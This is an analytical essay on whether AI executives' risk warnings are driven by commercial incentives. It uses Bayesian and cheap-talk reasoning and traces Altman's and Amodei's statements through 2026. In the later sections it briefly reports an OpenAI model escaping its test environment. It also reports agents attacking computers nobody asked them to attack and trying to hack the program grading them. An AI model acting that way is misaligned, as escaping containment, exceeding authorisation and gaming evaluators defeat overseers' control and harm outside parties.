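The suspicion is harder to dismiss for "pacing", an agreed slowdown in the most advanced work, which Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk all endorsed in September, according to Johnston. If every company slows down together, the leaders may keep their lead. But they would also delay the products their investors are paying for, and with the figures used earlier, each year of delay costs a sixth of the value of AGI. A leader might accept that loss if it otherwise expected to fall behind. More than 1,000 lab employees had endorsed the same idea in July, and most of them have much less to gain from their employer's market position than its founders do.

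### Why more executives don't sound the alarm

If warnings of danger helped sell AI, more heads of large technology companies would be expected to give them. In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely compared their statements about extinction and found that Elon Musk was the only current leader of a very large technology company who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Tim Cook, then running Apple, called for regulation without answering the question about extinction. Sundar Pichai of Google was a partial exception, since he had mentioned the possibility of humanity losing control.

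Lovely also retells a story from a book by the reporter Cade Metz. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner and brought researchers along to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want legislators to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. If the story is accurate, at least one executive with a great deal at stake had privately concluded that talk of danger was bad for business.

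One weakness of the comparison is that Microsoft and Amazon have profitable businesses to protect, so they have much to lose from regulation and don't need dramatic warnings to attract capital. A young lab that has to raise billions before it makes a profit might gain more from such warnings. Lovely's evidence shows that not every company benefits from warning of danger, but it can't rule out that Anthropic does.

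Lovely also found that the leaders of AI labs were becoming more optimistic as their companies grew. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023 he was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction. Amodei published a long essay in October 2024 about how well things could go. Lovely thought that investors and regulators were pushing these leaders towards optimism, and that AI companies no longer needed doomsday fears to attract money, if they ever had.

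Two years later, this half of his account fits poorly, since Amodei, Altman and Musk all now talk about slowing down to keep their models under control. The other half fits better, at least for Huang, who still calls the idea of AI ending humanity nonsense. The remarks by Nadella, Zuckerberg and Bezos that Lovely collected are too old to show what they think now. According to Alexander, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. The industry is still split, and most of those in it who warn of danger run the leading labs.

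A cynic can fit Altman's record to the theory, but does so by choosing plausible motives after hearing what Altman said. On this account, Altman warned of danger in 2015 because a new nonprofit needed donors, stopped in 2024 because a growing business needed freedom, and began again in 2026 because fear helps sell shares.

Alexander says that a plot by companies to profit from fear would be "incredibly dumb", because it would defeat itself. Events in 2026 give him some support. In June, according to The Next Web, the White House used national security powers to force two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide. Whatever the reason for that order, a company that calls its own technology dangerous makes the next order easier to justify. Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already planning a bill to ban superintelligence, cited the admissions of "the very people building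 this technology". Meanwhile, President Trump called the fear of AI taking over the world a hoax, so Anthropic had annoyed both supporters of strict rules and those who wanted none.

The warnings haven't won Anthropic the loyalty of the safety movement either. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late November, Anthropic was a trillion-dollar public company and was losing allies who had helped to create it. The successful share sale shows that investors tolerated the warnings, but not that they paid more because of them, since nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if Coxon had kept quiet.

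The fact that a plan is foolish doesn't prove that it doesn't exist. Alexander isn't neutral, either. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) defends a backup plan in which companies that care about safety stay ahead of the others, and it disputes the view that their employees are obliged to quit. His hope for that plan gives him a reason to want people to trust Anthropic.

### Sincere warnings that also sell

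Serazio says a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, and that it helps sell AI whether or not anyone intends it to. He doesn't claim that the people giving warnings are lying. His account is more believable than a plot, because it doesn't require hundreds of employees at rival companies to keep a secret.

This charge also explains less. If Coxon's post raised the value of AI companies, that would not explain why he believed what he wrote, because the belief came first. Commercial incentives would explain such warnings only if they affected who speaks or what they say. A company might, for example, tolerate employees who talk about extinction because such talk does it no harm, but discipline those who criticise its treatment of customers. Every statement the public heard would then be sincere, but the company's interests would have influenced which ones it heard. Showing this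 would require evidence about employees whom the companies silenced.

David Karpf, another critic of the industry, says in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that the warnings aren't just marketing and that the insiders believe them, but he sees no reason for anyone else to. He points out that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalists, an online and Californian community with a long-standing interest in superintelligence. On his account, people in the labs may agree about the danger because they share friends and reading, a selection effect that would not require financial incentives.

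### The critics' own incentives

Critics and safety organisations have interests too. In one online argument, a participant noted that the safety nonprofit MIRI pays Eliezer Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and his colleague Nate Soares $235,000. The participant argued that if the two announced that the risk was very low, donors would probably stop giving and both would lose their jobs. Others replied that these are ordinary sums in AI. A researcher who prepares for catastrophic risks at OpenAI starts at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps half a million in equity, and the founder of a successful AI company can become a billionaire.

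Yudkowsky answered that someone had once given him cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind, and that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told a supporter who was paying for rapid progress in AI that alignment might need work first, and in the early 2020s he announced that this work would not be finished in time. The first change put his funding at risk. But both times he became more worried, so neither change shows whether his donors would stay if he became less worried.

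Sceptics also have something to sell. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have a 2025 book, *The AI Con*, which argues that existential risk is a scam. Merchant lives partly on subscriptions from readers who dislike the technology industry, and he asks for more subscriptions in the middle of his article on Coxon. These sums are tiny compared with the value of a founder's shares, but a reputation can be just as hard to give up. A writer who has called something a scam for years would find it embarrassing to change her mind.

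The campaign against the warnings also had money behind it. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack on people who warn about AI, such as calling them a cult or linking them to the "woke left". All nine spiked right after Coxon resigned. He found that the most active accounts included Andreessen Horowitz, political groups with ties to the industry, and the White House. However, he picked the accounts because they were spreading these attacks, so one can't tell from his data what share of all the criticism came from the industry. One would also expect a spike after any post with 150 million views. He found active critics with no known ties to the industry, and he acknowledges that the safety groups are well funded too.

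Critics have attributed nearly every estimate in the debate to self-interest. They say Huang puts the risk at 0% because he sells chips, Amodei puts it at 25% because he sells shares, and Yudkowsky expects disaster because his donors do. If a desire for money can explain an estimate of 1% and an estimate of 25% equally well, neither estimate is evidence that money produced it.

The explanation is informative only if a critic says in advance which firm gains from which message. Anyone who thought in August that alarm attracts investors should have expected Anthropic's press office to repeat Hubinger's warning in September, but it talked about safeguards instead. OpenAI offers another test, since Serazio reports that it is also considering a share sale. Altman's warnings should get stronger as the sale approaches if alarm attracts investors, and he should sound more like he did in 2024 if reassurance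 does.

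## What each explanation predicts and how far to discount an interested speaker

Jensen Huang would sell fewer chips if governments halted AI development, but that doesn't make his 0% risk estimate wrong. Rejecting a claim just because it serves the speaker's interests is what philosophers call a circumstantial ad hominem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies find that their factories' pollution is within the law. The studies may still be sound even though the result suits the industrialists.

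A listener who can check a study or an argument doesn't need to know who paid for it. But if an executive puts the risk at 1% and gives no reasoning that anyone could check, her word is most of the evidence, so it matters how she came to give it. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) points out that people should treat medical advice from a doctor differently from advice on an anonymous blog. A speaker's motive can reduce how much a listener learns from a statement, though it can't show that the statement is false.

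### How much to discount a low estimate

Hahn and colleagues calculate the size of the reduction with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing it if a claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should leave the probability unchanged.

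Suppose the risk from AI is either high or low, and a listener thinks there is a 30% chance it is high. She asks an honest expert who is right 80% of the time, and the expert says "low". The expert had an 80% chance of saying this if the risk is low and a 20% chance if it is high, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The listener's odds in favor of low risk were 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1. She multiplies them by 4 to get about 9.3 to 1, which puts the chance of high risk at about 10%.

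Now suppose the expert owns shares in an AI company, and there is a 50% chance that she would say "low" whatever she found. Half the time she is honest, which contributes 0.4 to the chance of hearing "low" if the risk is low and 0.1 if it is high. The other half adds 0.5 in both cases. The ratio becomes

(0.4 + 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1.5.

The listener's odds rise only to 3.5 to 1, so she puts the chance of high risk at 22%. The expert has moved her estimate by 8 percentage points instead of 20.

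Even a mild suspicion noticeably weakens the evidence. If the chance that the expert would say "low" regardless is only 10%, the ratio falls from 4 to 2.9. At 90% it is about 1.07, and the listener's estimate stays at 29%. The calculation is the same whether the expert is lying or has convinced herself, so a listener can apply the discount without deciding which.

This discount never raises the listener's estimate above the 30% she started with, however suspicious she is. Some critics go further and treat a company's reassurance as a sign of danger. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two theories of unreliable sources that differ on this point. In one, an unreliable source's statements are unrelated to the truth, so a listener should ignore them. The other allows for sources who tend to say the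 opposite of the truth, such as a used-car dealer who recommends the worse of two cars.

A reassurance is evidence of high risk only if companies give it more often when the risk is high. That could happen if they mostly reassured people after something had gone wrong. If a company had a 60% chance of issuing a reassurance when the risk was low and a 90% chance when it was high, a listener who had put the chance of high risk at 30% should raise it to 39% after hearing one. But a critic who argues this way needs evidence about when companies issue reassurances, and the companies' profits alone don't provide it.

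Warnings don't need the same discount if nobody gains by giving them. The expert with shares might say "low" for money, but she says "high" only if that is what she found. The chance that she says "high" is 40% if the risk is high and 10% if it is low, so the ratio is still 4, and her warning raises the listener's probability of high risk from 30% to 63%. Morgan and Stocken (2003) reached a similar conclusion in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, which studies financial analysts whose incentives are unclear to investors. Under certain conditions, an analyst who is on the investors' side can convince them of bad news but can never fully convince them of good news. An honest optimist at an AI lab has the same problem, because listeners can't tell her from a colleague who would have been optimistic whatever the evidence.

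If experts can also profit from warnings, a warning is no longer stronger evidence than a reassurance. If an expert had a 50% chance of saying "high" whatever she found, her warning would raise the listener's estimate only from 30% to 39%. Since people disagree about whether alarm helps AI companies, a listener may want to allow for both temptations. Suppose the expert has a 50% chance of being honest, a 25% chance of always saying "low" and a 25% chance of always saying "high". Either answer then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, so a warning raises the listener's estimate to 44% and a reassurance lowers it to 19%.

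What the expert says should also change the listener's opinion of the expert. In experiments, Collins and colleagues found that people trusted a source less after it made an unexpected claim, such as that Valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. In the example of the expert with shares, a listener who began with a 10% chance of high risk and hears "low" should put the chance that the expert would have said it regardless at 57%. A listener who began at 90% should put that chance at 79%. Both are reasoning correctly, but the worried listener will now give less weight to whatever the expert says next. This may partly explain why people who follow the same debate about AI can grow further apart.

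### Why unanimous colleagues add so little

A listener who distrusts one employee might ask ten. If each had an independent 50% chance of saying "low" regardless, and all ten said it, the ratios would multiply to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which would be very strong evidence.

But ten people at one company have the same incentive. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it makes them all say "low" whatever they found, and a 50% chance that all ten are honest, judge independently and are each right 80% of the time. Three "low" answers then have a combined ratio of 1.5, the same as one answer, and ten have a ratio of only 1.1. Ten honest experts would all say "low" only about one time in nine even if the risk were low, so if all ten do say it, the incentive is the most likely explanation.

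In this example, a single dissenter would make the other nine much more believable, because her answer would show that the employees were free to speak. Real incentives affect some employees and not others, so the effect would be weaker. Still, a company's reassurances should count for more if some of its staff publicly disagree with them.

A related formula applies to numerical estimates. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of experts who make similar errors is worth only a smaller number of independent experts. If J experts have errors with a correlation of ρ (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the equivalent number is

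n = J ÷ [1 + (J − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.8, 100 experts are worth about 1.25 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent experts can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.25.

High correlations between experts are common. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages of advertising it would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors were as correlated as their forecasts, the 13 together provided about as much information as 1.6 independent forecasters. Correlations between economic modellers ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. These figures may overstate how much experts share errors, because experts also agree when they are all accurate.

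For AI labs, the formula may be too generous. It assumes that the experts' errors cancel out on average, but a shared incentive pushes everyone's error in the same direction. If 100 employees each put the risk about five percentage points too low, their average will be too low by the same amount, and surveying 1,000 employees won't correct it.

Lu (2017) studied a listener with several advisers and found that it is better to consult people whose biases are small and opposite. Suppose the listener asks a lab employee who has a 50% chance of always saying "low" and a safety charity fundraiser who has a 50% chance of always saying "high". If both say "low", the likelihood ratio is 1.5 × 4 = 6, compared with about 1.6 when two lab employees with the same incentive both say "low".

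### When talk stops carrying information

So far we have assumed that the expert has a fixed chance of being honest. A cleverer speaker would anticipate how the listener will discount her words and choose them accordingly. Economists study this as cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker gives up nothing to make and that nobody can check at the time. Most estimates of AI risk are statements of this kind.

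*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a listener can learn from an interested speaker. Its best-known example can be recast with an AI founder as the speaker and a regulator as the listener. The founder knows how safe her model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator decides how much freedom to give the company and wants the amount to match the model's safety, so a model at 0.6 should get 0.6. The founder wants slightly more, the true safety plus b. Each loses the square of the difference between the freedom granted and the freedom they wanted.

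With b = 0.1, the founder can't get the regulator to believe an exact figure. If the regulator took her at her word, she would say 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. A regulator who expected this would subtract 0.1, so she would say 0.7, and so on until the numbers meant nothing.

A vaguer statement can survive. Suppose she says only whether the model is below or above some cutoff, a. The regulator then grants the midpoint of the range she names, which is a/2 or (1 + a)/2. For her to have no reason to lie, a founder whose model is exactly at the cutoff must like the two outcomes equally. The freedom she wants, a + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

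a + b = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the regulator grants either 0.15 or 0.65. A founder whose model is at 0.25 would like 0.35. Since 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65 is, she admits that the model is below the cutoff.

The founder can't use a third message. *Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025) gives the number of usable messages as the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, where b is the bias. With b = 0.1, two messages give 0.4 but three give 1.2. A bias of 0.01 would allow seven. As the bias grows towards 0.25, the cutoff falls to zero, and at 0.25 or above the regulator learns nothing from what the founder says.

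By Jiang's formula, even two possible messages reduce the regulator's average squared error by 63%, from 0.083 if the founder says nothing to 0.031. The founder also does better when she can communicate more precisely, so her bias hurts her too. The regulator learns more from the bad news, because "below 0.3" is a narrower range than "above 0.3".

Nobody can measure b for a real executive, but the model helps in interpreting her risk estimates. If she would want permission to release an AI system however dangerous it was, she has no interest in common with the regulator, and her reassurances are worthless. Most founders presumably don't want to die, so they would agree with the regulator about a system that was nearly certain to kill everyone. A founder like that could credibly say "this one is too dangerous to release". But if she puts the risk at 1% instead of 5%, the regulator may learn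 only that she doesn't want to stop.

The model describes the most that cheap talk can achieve. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains that there is always another stable outcome in which the speaker's messages carry no information and the listener ignores them, even if the two have identical interests. Adding a witness can also limit communication. In an example in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), a witness increases the speaker's effective bias, which can reduce the number of usable messages. An AI executive testifying to legislators is in a similar position, because she knows that her investors are watching.

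Talk can be more informative if lying makes the speaker worse off. In an equilibrium studied in *Truth and Deception* (2026), even a small loss from lying makes talk fully informative. Competition between speakers may also help. A regulator could ask two rival labs to assess the same model, and bar both from releasing anything if their answers differed. Wolitzky shows that when a listener can respond to disagreement in a way that is bad enough for both speakers, each has a reason to tell the truth if she expects the other to, though he notes that this isn't necessarily realistic. The labs might also agree beforehand to tell the same lie.

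### Correcting a sincere speaker

A founder who sincerely overrates her model is easier to correct for than one who exaggerates on purpose. Suppose she always overestimates its safety by 0.1 and sincerely reports her estimate. A regulator who knows this can subtract 0.1 and recover the truth. With a calculating founder whose bias is also 0.1, 37% of the regulator's original squared error remains. Unlike the sincere founder, she changes her number when she learns that the regulator is correcting it.

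The same method works for probabilities. The debaters who persuaded themselves of their assigned side shifted their odds by a factor of about 1.3. If a lab employee's lean lowers her odds of disaster by that factor, her 1% should become 1.3%. If it lowers them by a factor of 25, her 1% should become 20%. Nobody has measured the lean for AI risk, and a listener who knows only that the factor is somewhere between 1.3 and 25 has learned little from her estimate.

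Readers can correct for the speaker's bias only if her estimate responds to the evidence. If she would have arrived at 1% whatever she found, the estimate gives them no information about the risk.

### Telling the explanations apart

Stock analysts often recommend shares too favorably, and their critics have similarly asked whether they are pleasing clients or really are that optimistic. *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) found that recommendations were more favorable where the analysts' employers had larger conflicts of interest. Lying by analysts would produce this pattern, but so would banks seeking business from companies that their analysts already admired.

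*Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) separated these possibilities by comparing analysts' share recommendations with their earnings forecasts. Company managers like favorable recommendations, but they prefer earnings forecasts that are slightly too low, so that they can beat them. An analyst who sincerely admired a company would be optimistic in both, while one who wanted to please its managers would praise the shares and lower the forecast.

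Malmendier and Shanthikumar examined stock analysts' recommendations and forecasts from 1994 to 2002. Among analysts whose employers had ties to an underwriter of the company's shares, those who gave the most positive recommendations made the most pessimistic forecasts. Unaffiliated analysts didn't show this pattern. Large investors discounted the inflated recommendations when they traded, but small investors didn't. By the study's measures, even among unaffiliated analysts, 44% to 76% showed strong signs of strategic distortion. This makes the 50% in the earlier example plausible for stock analysts, though AI executives may be more or less honest than they are.

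The test can show that an analyst is exaggerating for gain but can't rule it out. If her recommendations and forecasts are both optimistic, she may still be exaggerating, but by a small enough amount that her real optimism hides it.

Applying a similar approach to AI would mean looking for cases where the explanations predict different results. In the table, a "convenient" estimate is one closer to the one that would benefit the speaker financially, and the last column shows which explanations predict the same thing.

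| What to compare | Strategic misreporting | Motivated reasoning | Selection | Following the evidence | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private and public estimates | Private one is less convenient | They match | They match | They match | All except misreporting |
| One person's estimates as her stake grows | Public one becomes more convenient, private one doesn't | Both become more convenient | No change | Change only with new evidence | Misreporting and motivated reasoning, in public; selection and evidence, if there is no news |
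| Her estimates after she leaves and sells her shares | Public one soon moves to the old private one | Slow move away from the convenient estimate, or none | No change | Change only with new evidence | Selection and evidence, if there is no news; motivated reasoning too, if she doesn't move |
| Insiders and equally informed outsiders | Differ in public, agree when anonymous | Differ even when anonymous | Differ even when anonymous, and did before the insiders joined | Mostly agree | Motivated reasoning and selection, without earlier records |
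| Accuracy over many forecasts | Public errors lean the convenient way, private ones don't | Errors lean the convenient way | Errors lean the way the joiners already leaned | Errors lean neither way | The first three, if joiners leaned the convenient way and only public forecasts exist |

Private statements are the best test for lying. During the dot-com boom, Henry Blodget and his colleagues at Merrill Lynch urged the public to buy technology shares that they privately called "dogs". Finding no such contradiction is weaker evidence, since a careful liar may also be careful in her emails. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 40% chance that a founder is misreporting, and that 30% of misreporters would leave private records that match their speeches. If honest people's records always match, then finding a match should lower the critic's estimate from 40% to about 17%, but it gives her no evidence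 about which of the other three explanations is right.

It is hard to tell whether a researcher's growing stake affects her estimates, because AI shares tend to rise when AI improves. If she becomes more optimistic as her company gains value, she may be responding to her wealth or to the better models. A fairer test would use a change in her finances unrelated to news about AI, such as a vesting date her employer set years earlier. One employee's change of mind around such a date would prove little, but a pattern among hundreds would be hard to explain by evidence about AI alone.

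People who leave a company are also an imperfect test of whether financial incentives shape estimates. An employee may resign because she has become more worried, in which case losing her shares didn't change her estimate. She may still own shares or hope to work in the industry again. And if her convenient estimate protects her self-image more than her shares, she may keep it after her financial stake is gone.

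Outsiders are a fair comparison only if they know as much as insiders do. Lab employees see unreleased models, so their estimates may differ from university researchers' because they have better evidence. If so, the gap should shrink when labs publish what they know, and it should shrink less if the cause is motivated reasoning or selection, though outsiders may have biases of their own.

What a government should do depends on which explanation is right. In an earlier version of the analyst study, Shanthikumar and Malmendier pointed out that fines, and rules separating research from investment banking, are likely to work only if incentives cause the distortion. Penalties for false statements might likewise stop an AI executive from lying about the risk, but they wouldn't help if the company had hired only sincere optimists. In that case, a regulator would have to seek advice from people who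 had turned down jobs there.

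## What the same people say at other times, in private and under legal duty

If money shapes what Sam Altman says about AI, his statements should have become more commercially convenient as OpenAI grew from an idea into one of the world's most valuable companies. He has talked about AI's dangers since 2015, so outsiders can check whether they did. Dario Amodei has published essays on the subject for the past two years. A lawsuit has exposed some of the OpenAI founders' private notes, and Anthropic has described the dangers in a document that investors could sue over.

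### Sam Altman from 2015 to 2026

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in startups. His blog post that month, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He thought other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He was therefore ranking threats partly by how bad they could be, and someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% could agree with him.

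That June, Altman told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He also said that if he were president he might spend $100 billion on safety research, according to *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015). The first remark sounds like a joke and shouldn't be treated as an estimate of p(doom). But it suggests that Altman saw no conflict between fearing AI and investing in it.

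OpenAI started as a nonprofit at the end of 2015, and Elon Musk provided about $38 million of its early funding. In 2016, Altman's co-founder Greg Brockman told a Senate hearing that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away.

In May 2023, when ChatGPT was six months old and Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI, Altman asked the Senate for a federal agency to license powerful models. Later that month he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Bove (2023) reported in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*. Amodei signed it too. Altman sounded no less worried than he had eight years earlier, despite the large investment since then.

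Altman sounded very different when he returned to the Senate in May 2025. His written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Altman believed that "the good will outweigh the bad by orders of magnitude". He also promoted Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centers, and described an offer to other countries under which they would invest in it.

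This is the closest that the head of a leading AI lab has come to pairing a short timeline with a low risk estimate, though Altman gave no probability. If a catastrophe would be as bad as success would be good, and the expected good is 100 times the expected bad, the chance of catastrophe is about 1%. If he thinks extinction would be far worse than success would be good, the implied chance is even smaller. But he may only have been describing the future he expected if nothing went badly wrong, in which case his sentence implies no particular risk.

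Altman told the senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*). That is hard to reconcile with a licensing agency, which would make companies wait for approval. Goldman noticed that Altman's testimony barely mentioned AI safety, compared with dozens of mentions in 2023. His written testimony did say that AGI had to be safe to fulfil its potential and that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly.

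Politics and money explain this change better than new evidence does. Two years without a disaster are weak evidence about a machine that nobody has built yet, and Altman gave no new argument that AGI would be controllable. The 2023 hearing was mostly about safety and regulation, while the 2025 hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race", and each time Altman told the senators much of what they wanted to hear. Commercial incentives favored the same change, since Stargate needed investors and a government that wouldn't get in the way.

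OpenAI's lobbying also moved away from Altman's 2023 request. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, an April 2026 column, notes that the company lobbied against California's Senate Bill 1047 and tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for serious harm if it had not been reckless and had published safety reports. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. That month, after a man threw a firebomb at Altman's house, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but asked people to tone down their rhetoric.

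Altman's position changed again in September 2026. At a staff meeting he discussed the idea of OpenAI and rival labs slowing down together, and on September 13 he endorsed Amodei's call for "pacing". He said pacing would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)). OpenAI also paused training that month after one of its models escaped its test environment and reached the internet. At the end of November, Altman said OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026)).

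OpenAI had more money at stake than ever. It had raised $122 billion from Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others. In June it took the first formal step towards selling shares to the public, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its value at $852 billion. His warnings therefore got stronger as a share sale approached, as one would expect if alarm attracts investors.

The timing fits other explanations better. Altman changed his message three months after the filing, but within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, and soon after OpenAI's own models had broken into real computer systems. New evidence and public pressure arrived together, so it's hard to say which persuaded him. Slowing down may also have cost OpenAI less money than it seemed, because a pause in training frees chips for paying customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie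 promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

Altman's new position doesn't require him to give up much soon. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he and Brockman signed, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Altman added that these limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved.

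Someone who had always put the risk at 1% could have made nearly all of these statements sincerely. They could call AI the greatest threat to humanity, sign a statement about extinction, tell senators that the benefits were far larger, and support a slowdown after a frightening incident. The clearest changes were in what Altman emphasised and what he asked governments to do. Commercial incentives may have influenced both without changing his risk estimate or making him lie about it.

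### Dario Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei's record seems to move in the opposite direction, from a hopeful essay in October 2024 to a warning in January 2026 and then, in September, a call to slow down. The first change was smaller than it looks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, points out that Amodei had warned for years about biological weapons, loss of control and unemployment. In January he used starker language and gave some shorter timelines, including perhaps his most explicit forecast yet, that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years. He also remains hopeful, and his September essay opens with the diseases that AI might cure.

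Kahn thinks the January essay was sincere but also good marketing. Anthropic's safety work makes its models more reliable and easier to control, which business customers like. Amodei also repeatedly mentioned the written "constitution" that sets Anthropic's models apart from competitors'. This is a more plausible way to profit from a warning than frightening people into buying, because a customer who believes AI is dangerous has a reason to prefer the company that seems most careful.

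Amodei also wrote that Anthropic's co-founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If he keeps that promise, a $1 billion rise in the value of his shares will leave him $200 million richer after donations. The pledge weakens the personal motive but doesn't remove it, because $200 million is still a lot of money and people also enjoy having large sums to give away.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12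 months.

Both reasons concern recent developments, so new evidence plausibly explains his change of mind. But the change also suited his company. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic had a lead over its competitors to protect and was preparing to sell shares. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

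He had rejected a pause in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead and a pause would have protected it. He says the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, so the extra time would have been wasted. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is reasonable, but in both years his view matched his company's position in the race.

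Steps that Anthropic takes alone are better evidence, because they don't slow its competitors. On November 30, less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, Amodei announced that it had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

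Economists would call the delay a costly signal if it was too expensive for someone who didn't believe in the danger. At the 20% yearly return used earlier, delaying AGI by six weeks reduces its value by about 2%, or $21 billion if that value is $1 trillion. The real cost is probably lower, because Anthropic can use the chips for other work in the meantime. Protecting the weights also has commercial value, since a thief could copy the company's most expensive product.

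Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Investors may have liked the delay or been reacting to something else that day. This warning evidently didn't scare them away, but a single morning's trading can't show that warnings raise the value of AI companies.

Competition seems to limit what Amodei does more than what he says. He wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve the next one, but Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this almost indescribably inadequate. He compares the race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei is offering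 to slow down to 85. The gap between the two waits is what one would expect from someone who believes in the danger but fears losing to rivals, or from someone who mainly wants to bind those rivals.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that with the right choices, people can make the risks from AI "very small". This is compatible with his estimate of 10% to 25%, because he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. It still sounds like a retreat, and it came soon after the share sale. Suppose he thinks the risk is 2% if companies and governments choose well and 40% if they choose badly. An overall estimate of 25% would then mean he sees about a 39% chance that they choose well, and an estimate of 10% would mean about a 79% chance. A company with these views could quote the 2% to investors and the 25% to legislators without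 contradicting itself.

### What the Musk lawsuit disclosed

The best chance to compare public and private statements at OpenAI came when Musk sued Altman and Brockman for betraying the nonprofit he had helped to fund. His lawyers obtained Brockman's personal journal, and *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the most damaging entries.

In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating with Musk over control of OpenAI, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought that accepting Musk's terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". At a meeting on November 6, he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman wrote afterward that they couldn't say they were committed to this, and that if they were turning it into a b-corp (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". He also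 wrote that Musk could correctly say they hadn't been honest with him.

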